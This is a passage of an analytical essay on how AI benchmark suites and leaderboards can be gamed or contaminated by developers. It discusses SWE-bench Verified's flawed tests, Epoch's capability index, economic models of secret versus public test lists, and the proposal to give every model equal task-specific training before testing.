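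The new components were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest problems in MATH. Hugging Face also began counting the score expected from random guessing as zero, which changed how much each component affected the average. Some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost zero on MATH. Their developers might have trained them on problems like those in GSM8K, but the models might also have been unable to solve harder problems or to answer in the strict format that MATH requires. Other models scored zero on GSM8K but got respectable scores on MATH, because the colon no longer cut off their replies.

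The old ranking was still somewhat informative. Five of its top ten models kept fairly stable positions under the new tests, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which took first place. This would be expected if they were good models in general. But the old and new suites tested related skills, so some preparation for the old tests could also have helped with the new ones.

The second version also had problems. Developers could target IFEval cheaply, as Tülu 3's developers did later in 2024 with about 30,000 synthetic examples. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct MATH answers over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A model could therefore have lost more places to the grading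 fault than its developer might expect to gain from months of targeting.

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, about nine months after replacing the tests. In a post on the company's site, burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and directed readers to others, including Chatbot Arena and a leaderboard for models that interpret images.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

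A component can stop being informative even if nobody targets it. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

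OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For instance, one problem required a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

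These percentages imply about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best published result. Beyond that point, knowing what the hidden tests required would raise a score more than being better at fixing bugs.

OpenAI found that models did have such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled that a later version of the software had added a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't make clear. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text word for word.

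This is strong evidence of contamination, but not of deliberate targeting. The bug reports and fixes come from public projects that many developers use as training data, so a model could learn them without anyone targeting the benchmark. In that case a developer spends nothing to prepare for the component, and would spend little more to prepare for others that also draw on public projects. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it recommended, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

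### A composite that survives the loss of a component

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to keep comparing models after individual tests have saturated. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Nearly all of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. SWE-bench Verified was still on the list in September 2026.

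Most models have taken only some of the 59 tests, so a plain average would favour those that had taken easy ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope. The software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

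A missing score counts neither for nor against a model, but a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. When a model has several scores on one test, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. It also adjusts for random guessing and known errors in a test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 50% on each of ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.1 and equally noisy results. Its developer targets one of them and raises that score to 70%. Judged on that benchmark alone, the model would look about 8.5 points more capable, but its index score over all ten would rise by only about 0.8. If the model had just four scores, the same targeting would raise its index score by about 2 points. A broad suite therefore limits the effect of targeting only to the extent that the model has been tested on its benchmarks.

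The method also handles shared inflation well when ranking current models. If every new model gains equally from contamination on SWE-bench Verified, their order on the index need not change. But the index may exaggerate their improvement over older models that took the test before the contamination spread.

### When the index and real work disagree

Epoch AI has also compared its index with tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks including designing graphics and planning research. The graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a model's score is the share of those requirements it met. In the first round, published in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

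A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

Hong and colleagues name training to the benchmark as one reason why test scores differ from performance on real work. They also point out that benchmarks tend to contain only work that is easy to grade, while Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context and use judgement. A model can be better at one kind of work than the other without any targeting, so these results don't show that OpenAI prepared its model for the index's components and Anthropic did not.

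The sample is also small. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model that led by 62 points on three tasks and tied on the other eight would lead by 17 points on average.

An overall tie can also hide differences within the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Which model looks better depends on how much software engineering and mathematics the suite contains. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that the same two models were five points apart on Artificial Analysis' index in September 2026 and level about a week later, after the publisher had changed the components.

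GPT-6.2 Astra led on other tests of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. OpenAI could have prepared for that test, which was already public. It had much less opportunity to prepare for GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields that SemiAnalysis released in the same month as the model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still came first, despite poor results in software engineering.

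## How publishing the list of tests changes what developers work on

Computer makers tuned their compilers for matrix300 because it was on SPEC's list and took little work to speed up. Economists study such choices with principal-agent models. The principal, such as an employer, wants work done but can reward only what it can measure. The agent does the work and decides where to put the effort. A suite's publisher is roughly like the principal, but it rewards developers with places in a ranking instead of wages.

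### Rewarding one task when another matters too

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several tasks, some of which nobody can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right. If people do some work without a bonus, and the unmeasured work is essential and competes with the measured work for the same hours, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus.

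Suppose the principal can measure the tested work perfectly and the untested work not at all. As long as the agent still does some of both, their formula for the best reward per unit of tested work reduces to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of one more unit of tested work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of untested work, and d is the amount of untested work that each unit of tested work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 6. If d is 1.25, the best reward is zero. If tested work makes untested work easier, so that each unit of tested work adds half a unit of untested work, d is −0.5 and the best reward is 14.

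For a suite, a positive d means that work on the listed tests interferes with other abilities or uses up the budget for them, and a negative d means that the work transfers. How strongly a publisher should reward listed tests therefore depends on whether d is positive or negative, as does the argument that targeting builds a better model. But a publisher has less control over rewards than an employer does. In a weighted average, lowering one component's weight raises the others', and the publisher can't stop customers and investors from rewarding a high rank.

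### When it helps to announce the questions

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether schools should tell students what a test will cover. He compares this to police who can't watch every road. They can announce where they will be, which stops speeding there and nowhere else, or they can keep their locations secret. The better choice depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Lazear concludes that people who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, which means telling them exactly what the test requires.

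In an invented example, a publisher's suite can test 10 of 50 skills, and a developer gains 10 units for each tested skill it has prepared for. If the publisher hides which skills it will test, each skill has a one in five chance of being tested, so preparing for one brings an expected gain of 2 units.

| Cost of preparing for one skill | Skills prepared if the list is public | Skills prepared if the list is hidden |
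|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 | 50 |
| 3 units | 10 | 0 |

If this reasoning applies to AI developers, cheaper targeting strengthens the case for keeping the list secret. AI agents can now prepare a small model for a short test for a few dollars, so a developer who doesn't know which short tests will be used might prepare for every plausible one. Long tasks in simulated software can require a new environment for each kind of work, so a hidden list might lead developers to prepare for none of them. A hidden list could also favour large developers, who can afford to cover everything, over small ones.

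### Keeping the weights secret

A publisher can also announce the components but hide their weights. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea behind this to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examination would cover. The paper also describes how law schools responded when U.S. News ranked them by a published formula. Some cut their number of full-time students to raise the median admission score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

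In one model, an agent has two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the principal, who wants both done, doesn't know which. If the principal publishes how much each task counts toward the agent's pay, no choice of linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. To keep the weights secret, the principal announces two possible pay formulas and picks one at random, and the agent has to choose its effort before learning which one applies.

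Suppose one formula weights the two tasks 70/30 and the other weights them 30/70. An agent who puts 10 units of effort into one task earns either 7 or 3, while one who splits the effort equally always earns 5. The average is the same, so an agent who doesn't mind risk will do whichever task is easier, and only one who dislikes risk has a reason to split the effort.

Secrecy therefore works by exposing the agent to risk, which the principal must offset with higher wages. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than secret weights if the agent has no private knowledge of its costs, if it is too tolerant of risk to work on both tasks, or if the principal has little need for effort to be balanced between the tasks. Secret weights look better when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

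It isn't clear how much AI developers dislike this kind of risk. A company whose next funding round depends on one release may dislike it a lot, while a company that releases a model every month can expect good and bad draws to even out. Secret weights also don't encourage developers to work on skills that are missing from the list.

### Drawing a hidden task at random

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the tests themselves. In its model, the publisher wants a system that does well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance. The publisher knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others, perhaps from its own private tests.

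If the publisher announces a fixed list, the developer builds whichever model scores highest on it, and tasks off the list don't affect that choice. Truong and colleagues prove that a published fixed list can't guarantee the best outcome if it omits tasks that matter. The proof adds one omitted task important enough that a different model would be best, so it describes a worst case. Preparing a model for the list may also prepare it for the omitted tasks, but the publisher can't count on that.

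Suppose instead that the publisher scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private collection. The developer's best response is to prepare for every task it thinks the collection may contain, in proportion to how likely each seems. If the publisher has tests of coding, law, mathematics and medicine, but the developer thinks translation and office work are just as likely to come up, the developer will prepare for all six, including two the publisher has never considered. It prepares more widely because it expects more tasks to count, so it would do this even if it didn't dislike risk.

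The result depends heavily on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that

shortfall from the best outcome ≤ 4 × B × TV

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, which is at most 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the developer's expectations match society's priorities. If that share is 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.2, but at 25% the limit reaches 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. A developer who expects another set of mathematics and coding problems will prepare for those, even if the publisher keeps the list of tests secret.

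Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a leaderboard has to score new models repeatedly. In the repeated version of the game, the publisher draws k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. The developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and revises them after each draw. After t rounds it has seen m = k × t draws, which have a weight of m ÷ (m + N) in its beliefs, where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, that weight after 50 rounds is 20% if there are 2 draws per round and 56% if there are 10. If the collection leaves out some skills, the developer gradually learns this and stops preparing for them.

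The publisher can restore the incentive by finding kinds of task missing from the suite and adding them. User complaints, failure reports and coverage audits can reveal these gaps. In the model, the publisher shifts a fraction ρ of its sampling towards a newly found gap in each round. If ρ is 0.1, about 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus an error that depends on how narrow each correction is. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't restore the incentive, because the developer is learning which kinds of task appear.

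### How many tasks to draw

Drawing more tasks makes a score less noisy but reveals more of the collection. Truong and colleagues combine these costs in one formula for the long-run loss per round:

L(k) = σ² ÷ k + k ÷ (ρN + k)

The first term is the variance of an average over k tasks, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. The second is an upper limit on the harm from leakage, given that old observations lose their value as the publisher corrects the collection. If ρN is greater than σ², the loss is smallest at

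k* = σρN ÷ (√(ρN) − σ)

For a suite with N = 400 tasks, a correction rate ρ of 0.1 and an illustrative score noise σ of 0.4, ρN is 40 and k* = 16 ÷ (6.32 − 0.4) ≈ 2.7.

| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.200 | 0.216 |
| 40 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

Three is the best whole number of tasks, but a leaderboard could hardly use so few. An average over three tasks has a standard error of about 23 points on a 100-point scale, and leading models are often within a point of each other. Giving every model the same three tasks would cancel some of the noise.

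The formula also gives equal weight to a unit of variance and a unit of leakage. A publisher who gave variance ten times as much weight would draw 10 tasks instead of 3.

Truong and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in which σ was √2, although scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With a correction rate of 0.01, the best number of tasks to reveal was 9.7 according to the formula and 3 in the simulation. With a rate of 0.1, it was 11.5 according to the formula and 34 in the simulation, though many other numbers did almost as well. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to reveal more or fewer tasks than for choosing the exact number. It implies that a publisher with a large pool of tasks who corrects gaps quickly can reveal more.

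### Simulated developers

The simulations use the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro. Truong and colleagues used these answers to estimate eight underlying skills and worked with a pool of 400 questions. The publisher knew 90 of the 400, which covered only four of the skills. Society valued all eight skills equally, and each simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among them.

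When the publisher announced its tasks, the developer's model fell short of the best outcome for society no matter how many tasks it announced. When the publisher instead tested on a hidden random task, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. Developers who knew about fewer skills did less well.

Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the publisher drew more tasks. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. Drawing many tasks and correcting slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues think many benchmarks do this. They note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

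The simulation treats capacity as fixed, so every gain in one skill lowers another. It therefore can't settle the dispute over whether preparing for a varied list makes a model better at everything. The eight skills also come from patterns in which questions the 48 models got right, and those patterns don't show which kinds of training improve other skills.

Hiding tests can change scores even if developers do nothing differently. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched most closely. In runs where language models played the developers, replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed this gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following,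 clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap widened because the private versions tested a slightly different mix of skills. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning. Developers had already improved reasoning because the rest of the suite rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose while customers were no better off. When the suite started with a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in runs where developers followed fixed rules.

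Dave and colleagues set the direction of these shifts by hand and present the results as hypotheses. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from the scoring, and hardly any came from what developers chose to improve. The study is therefore better evidence about how private tests can mismeasure a model than about how secrecy changes developers' work.

It is hard to tell from published scores whether real developers favour the tests they advertise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those on which a leading laboratory had reported a score and those on which none had. It then estimated each model's capability from each group and found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for the reported benchmarks or chosen flattering ones to report. But developers can also prepare for public tests they never report, which would make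 the estimates from the two groups similar.

### How the choice of components steers effort

Some features of a public suite lower the cost of targeting it. Others don't change the cost of each component but affect which skills a developer works on.

| Feature of the suite | Cost of targeting | Where effort goes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate components | Lower per component | Towards the duplicated skill | Transfer experiments for cost; inference for effort |
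| Shared answer format | Lower | Little lasting change | Format experiments for cost; inference for effort |
| Public training sets | Lower | Towards tests that have them | Training experiments for cost; inference for effort |
| Unequal weights | Unchanged | Towards heavily weighted tests | Economic theory |
| Untested areas | Unchanged | Away from those areas | Theory and experiments with small models |

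Near-duplicate tests affect both the cost of raising the overall score and where developers direct their effort. Suppose a suite has five equally weighted components, each testing a different skill, and the publisher adds three more mathematics tests that need the same preparation as the first. Mathematics now makes up half of the score instead of a fifth. A dataset that adds 4 points to every mathematics test used to raise the mean by 0.8 points and now raises it by 2. The suite has more tests, but a point of overall score costs less than half as much, provided the gains carry over to the added tests.

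A shared format also makes preparation easier, but only until a model answers in the expected form. It probably has little lasting influence on which skills developers work on, unless the format keeps certain kinds of work out of the suite, as multiple choice does with writing long reports.

Public training sets save developers from writing examples, as they did in Apple's experiments with web text. If two components carry equal weight and only one has a training set, a developer will probably start with that one. Withholding the set might do little to stop a large company, which can generate its own examples, but it would be a bigger obstacle for a small one.

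Weights determine how much a developer should be willing to pay for a point on each component. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use the approach of Holmstrom and Milgrom to work out what the weights should be. For a single test item, the best weight is

v = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how much it improves for a given effort, s is the random variation in results and r is the developer's dislike of risk. With w = 10, x = 4 and r × s = 1, the weight is 8. If r × s rises to 4, the weight falls to 5, because developers are reluctant to work on items whose results depend on luck. Without random variation, the weight equals the item's value, however easy the item is to improve. Working on easy items first is therefore a problem only when those items carry more weight than they are worth.

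Haupt and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter models to estimate the cost of improving items from OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest method for half of the items, reinforcement learning for 35% and further pretraining for 14%. A typical item in the pretraining group cost 29 times as much to improve as one in the fine-tuning group. If all items count equally, a developer has much more reason to work on those that fine-tuning can improve. The costs may be quite different for leading models, which are far larger.

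A skill left out of the suite has a weight of zero. In the Apple experiments, a model prepared for ten tests of science, trivia and common sense did worse at arithmetic and logic than one trained on unfiltered text. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a model in which a common benchmark can draw competing developers towards the same capabilities, so developers may neglect the same skills as their rivals.

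Even a long list of tests can miss what people want from AI. Haupt and colleagues matched OLMES items to kinds of work and compared them with a survey of 1,500 workers. Only 6% of the matches, by weight, were to activities where workers wanted AI both to take over tasks and to assist with them. The measure covers only workers' preferences, and a language model did the matching.

Hiding only the test items leaves these incentives in place. Hiding the list as well would prevent a developer from working out, as Gordienko and colleagues do, the cheapest set of components to target for first place.

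### The case for publishing

Outsiders can't run a private test. *K-Bench* (2026) measures models on 178 requests that scientists and other users sent to a commercial research agent. Its makers are releasing the scores and the analysis code, so anyone can check the calculations, but they are keeping the requests private. If they stopped running the benchmark, nobody could add new models to the ranking.

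Publishing a suite also lets outsiders find its mistakes. Researchers found wrong answers in MMLU because they could read the questions, and OpenAI's engineers inspected the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified and showed that they rejected correct fixes. A private suite may contain just as many errors, but only its publisher can find them. Independent checks matter more if the publisher has a financial interest in the results, and Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may sell services to the developers they assess.

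Publishing the list also gives developers fair notice. A developer who knows what a test requires can fix an answer format that would make correct work score zero. If the publisher hides the format too, the ranking will partly reflect which models happened to train on something similar. This could be a serious problem for agent tests, where some models do much better in their maker's scaffold than in an unfamiliar one. Developers can also learn from a public list what to improve, which is useful if the publisher has chosen the tests well. For example, a publisher who wants models to get better at reading medical records can achieve more by announcing a good test of that skill than by hoping developers guess that it matters.

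A publisher can reveal the answer formats, scoring rules and a few sample tasks, but keep the other tasks secret until it has used them. Releasing the used tasks would let outsiders look for errors and rerun old rounds. It would also show developers what kinds of task the publisher tends to choose, which is the leakage that Truong and colleagues model. The publisher would therefore have to keep adding kinds of task that it had missed.

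## Competition between developers, and giving every model the same preparation

A developer deciding whether to target a suite also has to consider its rivals' scores. A cheap dataset worth one point won't change the ranking when the leading model is ten points ahead, but it can decide which model comes first when the lead is 0.2 points.

Leading models' ratings have moved closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* tracks ratings on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Chen and colleagues add that scores bunch together on old tests that every strong model passes and on new ones that nearly every model fails.

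An invented example shows how this affects incentives. Developer A's model scores 70.0 and developer B's scores 69.8. Preparing for the test adds one point to a model's score and costs 2 units, and first place is worth 10 units more than second. Each developer has to decide whether to prepare without knowing what the other will do. The table shows each developer's gain after costs.

| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
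|---|---|---|
| A does not prepare | A 10, B 0 | A 0, B 8 |
| A prepares | A 8, B 0 | A 8, B −2 |

In every cell, one of the two developers would do better by switching. If neither prepares, B can take first place by preparing. A then has to prepare to win it back. Once both prepare, B gains nothing from its 2 units and would do better to stop. A can then save its own 2 units by stopping too.

The developers could reach a stable pattern only by choosing at random, with A preparing 80% of the time and B 20%. B would then come first in just 4% of rounds. A, which has the better model, usually prepares to defend a place it would have held if nobody had prepared. If preparation cost 12 units instead of 2, neither developer would prepare.

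### Preparing every model instead of none

A publisher can try to stop preparation by hiding tests or policing training data. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead proposed training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Chen and colleagues call this tune-before-test, and other researchers call it train-before-test.

The proposal came from the comparison of 56 base models in which newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to separate the effect of age from that of training compute. They fitted the formula

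accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point below which models do no better than guessing. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. After all the models had trained for three passes on the same task data, θ was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones, often rising ten points or more from chance level.

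Accuracy still rose with compute after the training, and more regularly than before. Once older models had trained on 64,000 examples for MMLU, compute explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether preparation could produce a lead as large as the one newer models had over older ones. They copied the older models and trained only the copies on the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers trained both groups further on the same data, the lead disappeared.

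Another experiment suggests that the newer models were better at multiple choice. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no clear advantage when the software compared the probabilities of whole answers. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU itself vanished when the software compared whole answers. Memorised MMLU questions would not explain the lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

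Equal preparation also changed the ranking of the 56 models. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with largest moves of 21 and 16. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at the same compute, but after the training the three families performed much alike.

### Rankings on 24 tests

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equally prepared models would rank the same way on different tests. They compared 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 in total.

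They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
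| Language understanding benchmarks with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means that they do so for 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The training itself might have produced this agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the base models before this training, by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. That ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.78, so the order reflects something the base models already had. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models, at a tau of 0.51.

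Part of the agreement between rankings comes from the range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, because size alone puts many pairs of models in the same order on every test. Leading models differ much less in strength, so their rankings may agree less. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and only two of the remaining 24 require a model to write out its answer.

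The result weakens one reason for a publisher to run a broad suite. If every model is equally prepared, the ranking on one such test predicts the rankings on the others fairly well, so more tests of the same kind add less information. This agreement could also make the overall ranking more stable, since Zhang and Hardt's earlier work found that suites were most sensitive to small changes when their components disagreed.

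### The ranking game

Chen and colleagues put the contest between A and B into a general form. The publisher first decides how much common preparation, Δ, to give every model, which can be none. All developers then choose their own extra effort, e, at the same time. A model with ability θ gets the score v(θ, Δ + e), and its developer receives

payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

R is the reward for a place in the ranking and c is the cost of the effort. Chen and colleagues assume that effort has diminishing returns, that a stronger model scores higher for the same effort, and that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one grows with the target score.

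An outcome is stable if no developer can gain by changing only its own effort. Under these assumptions, more capable models rank higher in any stable outcome. The developer in last place would therefore stop its effort, since it finishes last anyway. The developer above it could then stay ahead without any effort, so it would stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place. So the only possible stable outcome is that no developer targets the test.

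That outcome lasts only if overtaking never pays. For every place r below first, it requires

cost of overtaking the model in place r − 1 ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

If the condition fails anywhere in the ranking, no stable outcome exists. The proof covers developers who each make one definite choice, so it doesn't rule out a stable outcome in which developers choose at random, as A and B do.

The pressure also depends on how rewards are spread across the ranking. If only first place counts, the pressure falls on the developers of the top two or three models. If customers consider only the top five, it falls on those around fifth and sixth place. When rewards decline gently down the ranking, developers have less reason to try to overtake each other because each step up gains them little. By the same reasoning, a publisher who groups close models into tiers would move the pressure to the boundaries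 between tiers.

### How common preparation makes overtaking expensive

When every model receives the same preparation, they all gain the easy points, so each further step of training adds very little for a developer that then wants to overtake a rival.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect from their Winogrande experiment, in which they had trained the five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. The table shows the least extra training any model would need to overtake the model above it.

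| Common preparation | Extra training needed to change the ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 18 steps (144 examples) |
| 3,000 steps (24,000 examples) | 384,668 steps (about 3.1 million examples) |

The larger figure is extrapolated from the fitted curves to 128 times the longest run in the experiment. The curves are nearly flat there, so a small error in their shape could change the figure greatly. It also comes from a single model family, with size used as a proxy for ability. The experiment is stronger evidence that overtaking becomes harder than it is for any estimate of how much harder.

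Eight other benchmarks mostly fitted the assumptions. On HellaSwag, however, extra training could not raise a smaller Qwen model's score above a larger one's, so the smaller model's developer would have had no reason to try. Chen and colleagues expect real competitors to be closer in ability than these models were.

Their formula suggests that a little common preparation can be enough. For the pair of models that is hardest to keep in order, the weaker one starts about 14 steps behind and gains only a third as much from further training. If moving up a place is worth 1,000 steps of training, about 4 steps of common preparation would make overtaking not worthwhile.

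That small number depends on the weaker model learning slowly. If both models learn equally well, the same formula gives 72 steps. If the weaker one also starts only one step behind, it gives 999. Common preparation therefore has to be most thorough when the models are nearly equal, which is also when their developers have the strongest reason to target the test.

### What it would take for a whole suite

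A developer prepares one model for a suite, but a publisher using tune-before-test has to prepare every model separately for each component. For the first Open LLM Leaderboard, with more than 7,500 models and six tests, that would have meant over 45,000 preparations. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each combination of model and benchmark, so their 1,464 prepared models took at least 4,392 training runs.

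They argue that the publisher could recover some of this expense by running fewer tests, because the rankings agree. This works if the publisher added the extra components to make the ranking more reliable. A publisher who added them to find out whether a model can handle medical records or office software still needs them.

Some preparation can serve several components. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by training all models on the same data the researchers had used for MMLU. When components share a format, both the developer and the publisher can save money.

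Skipping a component is risky, though. Suppose a suite has nine equally weighted components, and one model trails the leader by 0.5 points on average. If the publisher prepares every model for only eight components, the trailing developer can take first place by gaining just over 4.5 points on the ninth. Equal preparation therefore has to cover every component that is easy to target.

The publisher also needs suitable training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. When Wang and Heckel trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning collections, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. The publisher's choice of collection could therefore unintentionally favour some models. Wang and Heckel's own method needs only one labelled question, and accuracy varied by less than a point across three choices of that question.

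That solves the data problem for tests with short answers, where a model's attempts can be put to a vote. A long office project has no single answer to vote on, so to prepare every model for AA-Briefcase, a publisher would probably have to pay for the same practice material as a developer who targets it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also warn that public data may not make up for better private data that one developer has already used.

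Closed models are a more basic obstacle. A publisher can train an open-weight model on its own computers, but it needs the company's permission and tools to train a closed one, and Zhang and colleagues note that some providers don't make this easy. They hold the providers responsible for this and hope that such evaluations will encourage more openness. A company could also run the agreed training itself, but outsiders would have to trust that it had added nothing else. Until one of these arrangements exists, tune-before-test can't determine the order of the top models in a ranking that closed models lead.

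Applying the theory to a suite raises a further problem, because a suite has no true order for the ranking to recover if one model is better at coding and another at mathematics. Chen and colleagues' account has a true order because it describes one benchmark and gives each model a single level of ability. Gordienko and colleagues do model a whole suite, but they assume that only one of the competing developers trains its model.

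The experiments also do not show how one model would perform if it were prepared for every benchmark at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each benchmark, so preparing for one could not interfere with another. Customers get a single model, usually without training it further, and may care more about how it performs as delivered than about what it could learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing scores from both before and after preparation.

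### When rivals work on the same abilities

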